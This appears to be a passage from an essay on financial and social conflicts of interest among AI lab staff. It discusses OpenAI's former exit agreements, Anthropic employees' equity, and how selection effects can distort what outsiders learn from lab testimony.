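Kahn reports that for years OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company and let it take back their vested shares if they did. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even if it was never used, the provision could deter people from speaking openly, and several of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

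Ordinary share ownership puts milder pressure on staff. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In an online exchange, a critic argued that someone in such a job should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that staff who influence trade-offs between safety and sales lose money when the company chooses safety, and could lose a great deal if Anthropic dropped out of the AI race.

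He decided to accept the shares for now anyway, and promised to keep reconsidering. He wanted to be able to donate, but also gave weight to his own freedom, security and family. He pointed out that refusing shares would not remove every bias, because a salaried employee can also be afraid of annoying the boss.

Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares made very little difference to their decisions. The employee had pledged half the shares to charity and could not remember thinking about their value when arguing inside the company for something costly. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take the claim on trust.

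The employee's other arguments are stronger. Colleagues, friends and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably shape a person's views on AI far more than money does. Many colleagues also plan to give to the same causes, so those causes gain from Anthropic's success whether or not any one employee gives up their shares. This is a fair point about the individual, but it also means that one employee giving up their shares would hardly reduce the bias that Anthropic's donors have in common.

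Conflicts can affect what outsiders hear in either direction:

| Source of bias | Can make a lab look worse | Can make a lab look better |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Worried staff are more likely to resign and to speak when they do | People who trust a lab are more likely to join it and stay |
| Loyalty | Former staff may side with colleagues who lost an argument | Current staff know and like the people whose decisions they judge |
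| Shares | Someone with shares in a rival gains if customers switch | A lower share price costs the speaker money |

Differences in who leaves a lab and who speaks out can alone give a badly misleading picture of opinion inside it. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 200 are alarmed about its conduct and 800 are not. In one year, 30 of the alarmed and 40 of the others leave, and 15 of the alarmed leavers and 2 of the others speak out. The public might conclude from these 17 people that nearly 90% of the staff are alarmed. Inside the lab, the alarmed share has fallen from 20% to about 18%, and it will keep falling if the new recruits are all enthusiasts. A survey of those who remain would become more reassuring every year even if nothing about the lab had improved.

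Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or includes something others can check. Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromises and Karnofsky's admission about distorted risk assessments both went against the speaker's interest. The complaint about Superalignment's chips can be checked. Claims that a lab is reckless, or that its leaders are sincere, usually meet neither condition.

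Labs could also reduce the conflict directly by paying safety staff in cash instead of shares, an option Carlsmith considered. If total pay stayed the same, the staff who judge a model's safety would no longer lose money by finding a problem. But if giving up shares meant a large pay cut, able researchers who care about both safety and money might work on capabilities instead. Cash would not remove the pressure from friendships or fear of the boss, and executives, who own the most shares and make the final decisions, would still have the same conflict.
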